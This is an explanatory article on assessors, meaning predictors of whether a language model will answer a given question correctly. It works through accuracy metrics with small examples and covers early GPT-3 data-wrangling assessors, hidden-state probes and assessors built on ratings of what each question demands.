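# Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly: question-based assessors and the model's internal states

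## What is an assessor, and how is its accuracy measured?

An assessor is a model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a particular task before anyone runs the system on it. When the system is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the task is usually a question and success means a correct answer. Assessors are part of the field of AI evaluation, which usually reports a model's average score, such as 75 per cent on a set of exam questions. That average doesn't show which questions the model gets right, whereas an assessor gives a separate estimate for each question.

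Suppose someone has a spreadsheet with 65,536 rows of dates and times, typed in many styles and time zones, and wants them all in one format. They could convert one row as an example and pay a large language model to do the rest, but the model will get some rows wrong. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022), the first paper to apply assessors to language, uses this case to illustrate what a much smaller and cheaper predictor could do. The predictor takes each row as typed and estimates the chance that the language model will convert it correctly. In the paper's illustration, the row "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)" gets 0.87 and the row "20:12:20 GST (02/17/21)" gets 0.12. The user can then send the first row to the language model and convert the second by hand.

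The subject model is the language model whose success the assessor predicts. Each question or prompt is called an instance, and its success label is 1 if the subject model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Assessors can save money, but the more important reason to build them is safety. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that predictability should take priority over performance. They imagine six self-driving systems that each handle 62.5 per cent of journeys properly. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather knows when to take the wheel. Two others fail in ways that road and weather don't easily explain, so their passengers have no good way to tell when to take over.

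With the averages equal, the predictable car is plainly the better one, but the priority claim is stronger and needs an example in which the less predictable system has the better average. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give one in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictors of this sort. They compare a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day and often misses them at night with one that does better overall but fails at random. They judge the first safer because a human can take over at dusk. That seems right for cars. It is less obvious for someone asking a chatbot for dinner ideas, who loses little from a bad answer and may as well use the system with the higher average. Predictability alone is also worth nothing, as *Predictable artificial intelligence* concedes, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

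### The 2022 definition

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor as "a conditional probability estimator trained on test data" and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. Their notation is R̂(r | π, μ). The letter μ stands for the instance, π for a description of the system (its name, size or settings) and r for the result; the hat marks an estimate. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, a study of game-playing agents, write the definition out in full:

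R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here R(π, μ) is the actual score of system π on instance μ. For a given system and question, the assessor's output should be close to the probability that this score is r. When answers are either right or wrong, r is 1 or 0, and the assessor only needs to output the probability that r = 1. The definition also allows other results, such as a toxicity rating or a game score.

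It makes sense for an assessor to output a probability, even though each answer is either right or wrong. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an ideal assessor as one that would capture everything about success except this randomness.

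To build an assessor, researchers ask the subject model questions with known answers, grade its responses, and store each case as a record ⟨π, μ, r⟩. They then fit a classifier to these records. Almost any kind of classifier works. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), for example, uses both a random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees, and a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters.

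The title *Training on the Test Set* jokingly refers to training a model on its own test questions, which invalidates the test. Here only the assessor trains on the test results, and the subject model still must not train on the questions. The assessor needs test results because the subject model may have memorized answers from its own training data. Its accuracy on that data would be far higher than on new questions, so an assessor trained on those results would be too optimistic about new questions, which are the ones people want forecasts for. Test questions that have leaked into the subject model's training data cause the same problem.

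The assessor also needs its own test. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) splits the subject model's test questions into three parts with no overlap, one for fitting the assessor, one for choosing its settings, and one for measuring its accuracy.

### What an assessor takes as input

The inputs are usually model-independent features, which are numbers computed from the question without using the subject model. Examples are the number of words or negations in the question. Another example is an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that a separate text model produces to represent the meaning of a text, so that questions about similar things get similar vectors. Several of these studies use an OpenAI embedding model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers.

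"Model-independent" describes these inputs and nothing else about the assessor. The labels come from the subject model. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo write f(pᵢ) for the features of prompt i and zᵢ for the subject model's success label on it, and they fit the assessor h by making the sum

Σᵢ ℓ(h(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ is a penalty for a prediction that misses the label. The subject model enters this formula only through z, but it does enter. Suppose two language models answer the same thousand questions, and one tends to fail on medieval history while the other fails on unit conversions. The two assessors would start from identical embeddings and end up with different forecasts. An assessor therefore does learn about its subject model, entirely from the model's past successes and failures.

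A specific assessor predicts one subject model. Since π never changes, it drops out of the formula and the question is the only input. However, every new version of the language model requires another large round of testing and a new assessor. A generic assessor predicts many subject models, so it also needs some information about each model. This could include size and architecture, but companies often keep such details private. The model's results on a few test questions can be used instead.

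Both kinds of assessor are anticipative, which means they make their prediction without seeing the subject model's answer. Verifiers and content filters judge a finished answer, which is easier because the answer is itself evidence. But by then the compute needed to generate the answer has already been used, and if the output is an action, the check may come too late. A persuasive wrong answer can also mislead a checker, which is one reason *PredictaBoard* bars its predictors from using the subject model's output.

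*PredictaBoard* allows assessors to use readings taken inside the subject model while it processes the question. According to *Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model* (Lolaev, Paul and Kim, 2024), the original 2022 paper required an assessor to work without access to the system's internal workings. The advantage of such an assessor is that an outside auditor can build it without the developer's cooperation. Predictors that do use a model's internal workings are usually called probes.

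### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state, which typically contains thousands of numbers, called activations. In the usual design, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the vector at the end of the question can reflect the whole question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state at that point, before the model generates any of the answer. Unlike an ordinary assessor, this method requires the subject model to process the question, but the model does not have to write anything. The method is attractive because a hidden state might reflect what the model knows as well as the content of the question.

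A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a probe to detect whether a statement is true. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. One such probe, which used activations from the twelfth layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, told true test statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. A probe that predicts success is trained on questions labelled by whether the model answered them correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a very simple probe of this kind. They average the hidden states for the questions the model got right, do the same for those it got wrong, and draw a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is the position of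 its hidden state along that line.

### AUROC, Brier score and calibration

Suppose a subject model answers five questions, three correctly and two wrongly, and an assessor has scored each of them beforehand.

| Question | Assessor's score | Success label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

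AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The three successes (A, B and D) and two failures (C and E) make six pairs. A and B both outscore C and E, while D outscores E but scores below C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

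The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, the user lowers the acceptance threshold from 1 to 0 and, at each step, plots the share of successes accepted (vertical axis) against the share of failures accepted (horizontal axis). At a threshold of 0.7, the user accepts two thirds of the successes and no failures. Lowering the threshold further adds C, one of the two failures, then D, the last success, and then E, the other failure. The curve therefore has height 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the second half, so the area under it is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, the same number as before.

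The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and success label, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The last column of the table adds up to 0.86, and dividing by five gives 0.172. Because the error is squared, an assessor scores best on average by reporting the true probability. If a question has a 0.7 chance of success, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a prediction of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25.

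A Brier score should be compared with a baseline. Answering "50 per cent" every time gets 0.25, and people do little better at forecasting AI. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which *Predictable artificial intelligence* recounts, participants averaged about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. The baseline also depends on the subject model's success rate. An assessor that gives every question the average success rate q will score q(1 − q), which is 0.24 in the five-question example and less than 0.05 for a subject model that is right 95 per cent of the time, although the assessor doesn't distinguish between questions in either case. For comparisons between subject models, *PredictaBoard* therefore adds Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score on which this constant guess gets 0 and a perfect assessor gets 1. AUROC doesn't need this rescaling, because a constant guess gets 0.5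 whatever the success rate.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. If an assessor is well calibrated, the subject model correctly answers about 70 per cent of the questions that the assessor scored near 0.7. Five questions are too few for that check, but their mean score of 0.56 is close to the success rate of 0.6. An assessor can be well calibrated without ranking the questions, since giving every question a score of 0.6 would match the success rate exactly even though A and E would get the same score.

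The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is more dangerous. If the three right answers had scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two wrong ones had 0.96 and 0.95, every success would outrank every failure and the AUROC would be a perfect 1. Yet the mean prediction would be 0.97 for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the Brier score would be 0.365, worse than the constant guess. A user who trusts anything above 0.9 would accept all five answers, including the two wrong ones. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score reflects both faults, and statisticians can split it into one part for calibration and another, related to AUROC, for how well the predictions separate successes from failures.

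Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough marked answers, one can measure the actual success rate for a score of 0.96 and relabel the scale, but relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve a bad ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it suits the simple probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose score is a position along a line rather than a probability.

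All these numbers also depend on which questions the test contains. An in-distribution test uses new questions of the same kind as those in the assessor's training set, and an out-of-distribution test uses questions of a different kind. *PredictaBoard* trains its assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects, and uses other MMLU-Pro questions for the in-distribution test. Its out-of-distribution test is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 difficult reasoning problems.

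An assessor can do well on an in-distribution test by picking up quirks of the question set. For example, if the law questions in an exam happen to be long and the subject model is bad at law, length predicts failure on that exam but may not predict it elsewhere. Tešić and colleagues similarly point out that the weights learned by logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers for this job, depend on the mix of tasks in the evaluation, so they cannot be read as a measure of what the system can do. People seldom ask a language model questions from the benchmark used to train its assessor, so the out-of-distribution result is the better guide to how far they can rely on the assessor's predictions.

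## How did the first assessors of language models work, and how accurate were they?

Zhou and colleagues built the first assessor for language models in 2022 and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3 and a set of research models from Google. Three of the five researchers, Wout Schellaert, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, later extended the work from one kind of task to more than a hundred in a second study. Newer models replaced all of these subject models long ago, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. However, both studies compare an assessor with the subject model's own confidence in its answers, and they reach different conclusions about which predicts success better.

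### The tasks and the subject models

Data wrangling means putting messy data, such as a spreadsheet of dates and times, into a consistent format, or extracting one part of it, such as the domain name in an email address. In 2022 the largest GPT-3 model cost 6 cents per 750 words, which adds up over thousands of rows. Zhou and colleagues used a public repository of 119 data-wrangling tasks in seven domains: dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units.

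Each prompt contains up to ten solved examples followed by a new input, and the model has to continue the pattern. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. Davinci, the biggest GPT-3 model, answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly with one example, 68 per cent with four and almost 90 per cent with ten.

The success labels came from two earlier evaluations. One supplied 146,000 results from four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with zero to ten examples in the prompt. The other supplied 86,000 results from 22 Google models known as BIG-G, from 2 million to 128 billion parameters, with at most three examples in the prompt. Both evaluations ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. The same prompt then gets practically the same answer every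 time, so randomness in the answers hardly limits how accurate an assessor could be on this data.

### Yes/no features and a random forest

The assessor's input consists mainly of 54 yes/no features and contains nothing about the meaning of a question. A program finds these features by simple pattern matching, for example by checking whether a text contains digits, contains a dot or an at sign, or starts with a lower-case letter. The address "ebem@ws.edu" has a dot, an at sign and a lower-case start, and it doesn't begin with a digit.

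The program computes these features for every piece of text in the prompt. A prompt with two solved examples has two inputs, two outputs and the new input, which makes 5 × 54 = 270 features. With ten examples, there are 21 pieces of text and 1,134 features. These features are still crude. The dates "03/04/2021" and "25/12/2021" would look much the same to a pattern matcher, although only the first requires a language model to guess which number is the month.

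This was a generic assessor for all 26 subject models. Zhou and colleagues gave it each model's identity, number of parameters, and family, and whether the model was dense or sparse. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests. A tree might test whether the subject model has more than a billion parameters, then whether the new input contains a dot, and so on until only a small group of similar training records remains. If nearly all the records in that group are successes, the tree predicts success. The trees differ because each test can use only a random half of the features. The forest combines their predictions into a probability.

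Each tree had about 20,000 nodes, so a prediction would pass through roughly 14 tests per tree if the trees were balanced. The whole forest would then need about 1,400 simple comparisons per prediction, which is negligible compared with the computation in one pass through a model with billions of parameters. This assessor was much simpler than a language model, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues later described it as a smaller language model.

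### Keeping the test honest

Each question appears 44 times in the data, because four GPT-3 models each answered it with eleven different numbers of examples. The 146,000 results therefore come from only about 3,300 distinct questions. If the researchers had split the results at random, nearly every test question would also have appeared in training with another model's result. The forest could then have scored well by recognizing questions that most models fail.

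Zhou and colleagues prevented this by putting all of a question's results, for every model and every number of examples, in the same set, either training or test. That left 194,000 results for training and 38,000 for testing.

The assessor trained on some dates and had to predict success on others. No whole tasks or domains were held out, so this is an in-distribution test. The test set contains roughly 24,600 GPT-3 results, but they come from only about 560 distinct questions.

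### The assessor against GPT-3's answer probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then chooses one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers often treat as the model's confidence. Zhou and colleagues compared this confidence with the assessor's prediction on the same GPT-3 test results.

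| Subject model | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, answer probability | Brier score, assessor | Brier score, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million parameters) | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| All four together | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

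Both predictors did far better than a constant guess, which would have a Brier score of about 0.24. GPT-3's answer probability did better on both measures at every size. But the overall AUROC gap was only 0.013, and with about 560 distinct questions and no published margin of error, some of it could be due to chance.

The first assessor paper already compared features of the question with a signal from the subject model, and the model's signal predicted slightly better. However, the two predictors had different information. The answer probability is not anticipative, since it is available only after the model has written its answer. The assessor had the advantage of training on 194,000 graded results, mostly from the same kinds of task, while GPT-3's probabilities were used without any fitting.

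Someone who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out of a spreadsheet can run GPT-3 on everything and discard the answers it gave a low probability. The assessor is more useful to someone who wants to avoid the cost of running the model. It also needs only graded results, not answer probabilities. The Google evaluation had not recorded those probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues could report the assessor's accuracy for the BIG-G models but had nothing to compare it with.

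Calibration accounts for 0.019 of the 0.025 gap in Brier score between the assessor and GPT-3's own probabilities. The assessor's 0.135 consists of 0.024 for calibration and 0.111 for separating successes from failures, and GPT-3's 0.110 consists of 0.005 and 0.105. Zhou and colleagues suggest recalibrating the assessor's predicted probabilities afterwards. Perfect recalibration would lower its Brier score to about 0.111, almost level with GPT-3's unadjusted probabilities.

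The gap in ranking would remain, and it grows with the size of the subject model, from an AUROC difference of 0.007 for Ada to 0.027 for Davinci. The assessor's AUROC hardly changes after Babbage, while that of the answer probability keeps rising. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2022 work by Kadavath and others, in which larger language models predicted outcomes better across several tasks. Four models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, but if it did continue, assessors with inputs this simple would fall further behind the answer probability as models grew.

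### How much of the accuracy comes from the question?

The assessor's AUROC of above 0.9 partly reflects the number of examples in each prompt, not just the difficulty of the question. Davinci's success rate averaged 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the different numbers of examples, so a predictor that only counted the examples would already rank many successes above failures. Zhou and colleagues give no AUROC for a fixed number of examples, so it's hard to know how well the assessor would rank the rows of a single spreadsheet, where every prompt has the same number. The same doubt applies to GPT-3's answer probabilities, which probably also rise when the prompt contains more examples.

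The BIG-G results show a related effect. The assessor's AUROC was 0.894 for all the sparse models together and 0.884 for all the dense ones. Taken one at a time, 20 of the 22 models had a lower AUROC than their group. For the largest, with 128 billion parameters, it was 0.857. Pooling raises the figure because the assessor gets credit for predicting that large models succeed more often than tiny ones, which is no help to a user who has already chosen a model. (The two exceptions were the smallest models, which got fewer than 2 per cent of the questions right, so their figures depend on a handful of successes.)

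Zhou and colleagues also found the assessor less accurate on BIG-G than on GPT-3. They suggest that GPT-3 may be more predictable, or that the forest may have fit GPT-3 more closely because more of the training data came from it. If the second explanation is right, someone who cares about one model could give its results more weight in training.

The researchers retrained the assessor with different combinations of inputs to find out which ones mattered. Without the subject model's identity or number of parameters, the AUROC over all the test results was about 0.87. Adding either one raised it to between 0.91 and 0.92, and the number of parameters helped slightly more. The model's family, the wording of the prompt template and the number of examples in the prompt made little difference. However, the assessor's other inputs already reflected the number of examples, since a longer prompt fills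 in more of the features.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that family had a weak effect because different language models mostly solve the same questions, so knowing who built a model adds little once its size is known. They also acknowledge that the forest may have missed differences between families.

All the versions kept the 54 text features, so comparing them can't show which features were useful. The features were also specific to data wrangling, where the shape of a text is a strong clue to the task. An at sign, for example, helps identify a question about email but doesn't help predict how hard a logic puzzle is. Later assessors needed more general inputs, such as the embeddings used by Pacchiardi and colleagues or the ratings of what each question demands in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

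### Rejecting failures in advance

As a practical test, Zhou and colleagues set a very cautious rule: don't send a question to GPT-3 if the assessor gives it less than a 1 per cent chance of success. On the GPT-3 test results, the rule had these effects:

| | GPT-3 would fail | GPT-3 would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in advance | 5,114 | 226 |
| Sent to GPT-3 | 6,004 | 13,481 |

The rule rejects a little over a fifth of the questions, including 46 per cent of those GPT-3 would get wrong and fewer than 2 per cent of those it would get right. GPT-3 fails on 31 per cent of the remaining questions, compared with 45 per cent of the whole set. That rate is still far too high for a user to accept the answers unchecked, so at this threshold the assessor saves money but does little for reliability. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but also lose more right answers.

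The table also shows that the assessor's lowest probabilities were too low. It gave each of the 5,340 rejected questions less than a 1 per cent chance of success, so at most about 53 successes would be expected, but there were 226, or 4.2 per cent. Its probabilities were fairly close on average, and Zhou and colleagues call it well calibrated. In a spreadsheet, the error at the low end loses a few correct rows. It would matter more if the highest probabilities were too high, because users rely on a high score to accept an answer.

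Zhou and colleagues estimate that the rule also saves about a fifth of the computing cost. The real saving was probably smaller, because GPT-3's price depended on the length of the text, and the prompts most likely to fail are those with few or no examples, which are also the shortest. Adding a few more solved examples to those prompts is often better than giving up on the language model.

### From one task to more than a hundred

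The data-wrangling questions belong to BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo extended the approach to more than 100 BIG-bench tasks in *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2025). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who include two of these three researchers, report that the assessors predicted success on individual questions better than the subject models' own confidence did, and that the approach worked across model sizes.

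That reverses the result for GPT-3 on data wrangling. The most likely reason is that data wrangling was unusually favourable to the model's confidence. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-3 was relatively well calibrated on these tasks, unlike language models elsewhere. Where the model's confidence is less accurate, an equally good assessor could outperform it. Poor calibration would explain the assessor's better Brier score, but could not by itself explain a better AUROC.

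Answer probability can also be a poor way to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, because it measures how likely the model was to write a particular text. The two are nearly the same in data wrangling, where only one output is correct. But a model asked why the sky is blue could word a correct explanation in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, even if it is almost certain to get the explanation right. This makes probabilities hard to compare across a hundred tasks, some with one-word answers and others with whole sentences, since a wrong "yes" can easily have a higher probability than a correct paragraph.

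An assessor, meanwhile, benefits from the variety of tasks. Suppose a test has two tasks of equal size, and the subject model answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly on one and 10 per cent on the other. An assessor that only identifies the task and outputs the model's success rate on it has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it gives every question within a task the same score. With more than a hundred tasks that vary widely in difficulty, an assessor could raise its AUROC considerably this way. The model's confidence might still better predict which questions it will get wrong within each task.

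The two results can therefore both be right. Comparing the assessor's AUROC with that of the model's confidence within each task would show whether the assessor's advantage on BIG-bench extends to individual questions.

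## Which features of a question predict success best?

Ratings of what each question demands predict success about as well as a small language model that reads the whole text when the kind of question is familiar, and better when it is unfamiliar. The main evidence is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. However, the alternatives it tested were fairly weak, and a large language model produced the ratings, so their independence from any particular model is debatable.

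### Five kinds of input

The question "What is 3 to the power of 15?" is much harder to work out than "What is 15 to the power of 3?" because the first answer is 14,348,907 and the second is 3,375.

Surface counts, such as the number of words or digits, take almost no computation. They help when difficulty shows in the text, as when one question multiplies two-digit numbers and another multiplies seven-digit numbers. They capture little of what a question means, so two questions with different meanings can have identical counts.

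GloVe, a method from 2014, gives every word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The average of a question's word vectors reflects its topic, and usually differs quite a lot between a chemistry question and a law question. But averaging discards word order, so the two questions about powers get the same vector.

Text embeddings, like the OpenAI ones Pacchiardi and colleagues use, depend on word order, so the two questions would get different vectors, though probably similar ones. Any information these vectors contain about difficulty is a by-product.

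A fine-tuned language model takes the raw text of the question as input. Researchers take a small model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a chance of success, and continue training it on questions labeled by whether the model being assessed answered them correctly. In principle, the fine-tuned model can use anything in the text, including the size of an exponent. It can also pick up quirks of the training questions, such as the layout of a particular exam.

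Demand ratings measure how much of a named ability a question requires. The first question about powers should get a higher rating for quantitative reasoning than the second. Because the ratings are whole numbers, they miss fine differences. According to the *Nature* version, two similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings, even if the subject model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

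### How GPT-4o rates a question

The researchers wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks. If a question has a low atypicality rating, the subject model may have memorized the answer.

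Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and each step up means a tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer. Roughly, a question is at level *l* if it takes a sample of 10^*l* people to be 95 per cent sure that at least one gets it right. At level 3, about three people in a thousand could answer, since 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.95. The researchers didn't test the questions on samples of this size, but used the definition to guide their descriptions of the levels. For knowledge, they also matched levels 1 to 5 to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study.

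A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for an open-ended one.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, one scale at a time, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Each prompt contained the question, a description of the scale's six levels, three example questions for each level, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number.

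To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed large disagreements and settled smaller ones by majority vote. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and the raters' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o was therefore about as consistent as these raters, although raters from outside the project would have been a better check. GPT-4o did make some odd mistakes, such as giving "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for applied sciences, where the human raters gave it 0.

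### One question worked through

The ratings of a subject model's past questions also give a profile of its abilities. To find its ability in applied sciences, which include medicine and law, the researchers take the questions rated 1 for applied sciences and no higher on any other scale, and calculate the model's success rate. They repeat this for each level up to 5 and fit a falling curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences.

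The table below shows GPT-4o's actual ratings of a medical question about a 58-year-old man, but the abilities are invented for illustration. The last column is the model's estimated chance of meeting each demand, calculated as 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the ability and d is the demand.

| Scale | Demand | Ability (invented) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
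| Verbal expression | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Conceptualization, learning and abstraction | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Critical thinking processes | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
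| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Customary everyday knowledge | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Volume | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |

The *Nature* version gives a formula for combining these chances into one prediction:

S = [(c₁ʳ + … + c₁₈ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

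Here the c's are the 18 chances and g is the chance of guessing correctly. Of the three settings the researchers report, r = 0.25 ranked questions best. With r = 0.25, the 18 terms in the example add up to 17.15. For an open-ended question, g is 0, so the average is 17.15/19 = 0.903 and the prediction is 0.903⁴, or about 0.66.

That looks too optimistic for a model with only a 0.27 chance of meeting the applied-science demand. The many easy demands dilute the effect of this hard one. Raising the model's ability in applied sciences from 4 to 6 would lift the prediction only to 0.70. The formula also can't give a fully open-ended question more than (18/19)⁴, or 0.81, however able the model is. It still ranks questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.757, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

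The main assessor is a random forest, a specific assessor that takes the question's 19 numbers as input. It does not use the formula or the ability profile. If the subject model had failed most of the training questions rated 5 for applied sciences and at least 4 for natural sciences, the forest would probably give the medical question a low chance of success. A forest can thus learn that one unmet demand is enough to cause failure.

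### Demand ratings against word vectors and a fine-tuned model

The researchers predicted the success of 15 subject models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10 per cent of the questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84 per cent. Besides the forest trained on demand ratings, they trained another on averaged GloVe vectors, and they also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B.

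They tested all three assessors in distribution, then on tasks and whole benchmarks withheld from training. The 20 benchmarks contain 63 tasks. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten equal-width bands, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and compared the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of questions in each band.

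| | Demand ratings | GloVe vectors | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, in distribution | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.811 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error, in distribution | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.038 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

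All the figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate subject models. The figures for demand ratings come from the *Nature* version, except the in-distribution calibration error, which comes from the preprint. The figures for the other two assessors also come from the preprint. Where both versions give a figure for demand ratings, they differ by at most 0.002.

In distribution, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model rank questions equally well, but the ratings are better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC is 0.055 higher, and their calibration error is less than a third of the fine-tuned model's.

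Training on them also takes much less computation. The forest trains in about four seconds on a laptop processor for each subject model, while the fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But the four seconds don't include rating the questions. Each new question requires 18 long prompts to GPT-4o, which would normally cost far more than asking GPT-4o the question once. To save money by rejecting questions in advance, a user would need a cheaper rater, a much more expensive subject model, or many subject models that share the same ratings.

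The GloVe figure of 0.480 on new benchmarks is worse than guessing, and for Llama-3.1-405B it was as low as 0.389. This could be partly an artefact of the test. Suppose an assessor can learn nothing from the text of an unfamiliar benchmark and always predicts the average success rate on its training questions. When the withheld benchmark is easy, the remaining questions are harder than usual, so the assessor predicts a low success rate, and the reverse happens when the withheld benchmark is hard. If the researchers pooled the results of all the benchmarks before calculating the AUROC, this assessor would score below 0.5. The same effect could have lowered the other two assessors' figures somewhat.

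GloVe is also a weak representative of embeddings. The comparison includes no modern text embedding, so it can't show that demand ratings transfer better than embeddings in general.

### Why ratings might transfer better

An assessor that uses word vectors or raw text can easily learn the quirks of particular benchmarks, such as a correlation between the word "patient" and failure on hard medical calculations. A high rating for quantitative reasoning should mean much the same in a medical exam as in a physics exam, so what the assessor learns from one can apply to the other.

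An assessor with fewer inputs also has fewer chances to fit coincidences in its training data. Using only six of the 19 inputs gave an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as using all of them. The six were unguessability, logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, identifying relevant information, and calibrating knowns and unknowns.

Some of the forest's accuracy has little to do with ability. Using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, it reached an AUROC of 0.742 in distribution, so much of what makes in-distribution questions predictable is their format, length and familiarity. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.644. Using only the other 16 ratings, the forest reached 0.827 in distribution and 0.731 on new benchmarks.

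Even good ratings can't help much if none of the training questions resemble the new ones. According to the preprint, some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, have combinations of demands that hardly appear elsewhere. Withholding such a benchmark from training leaves the forest with almost no comparable questions. The researchers expect that a wider range of training questions would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the in-distribution level, but they have not tested this.

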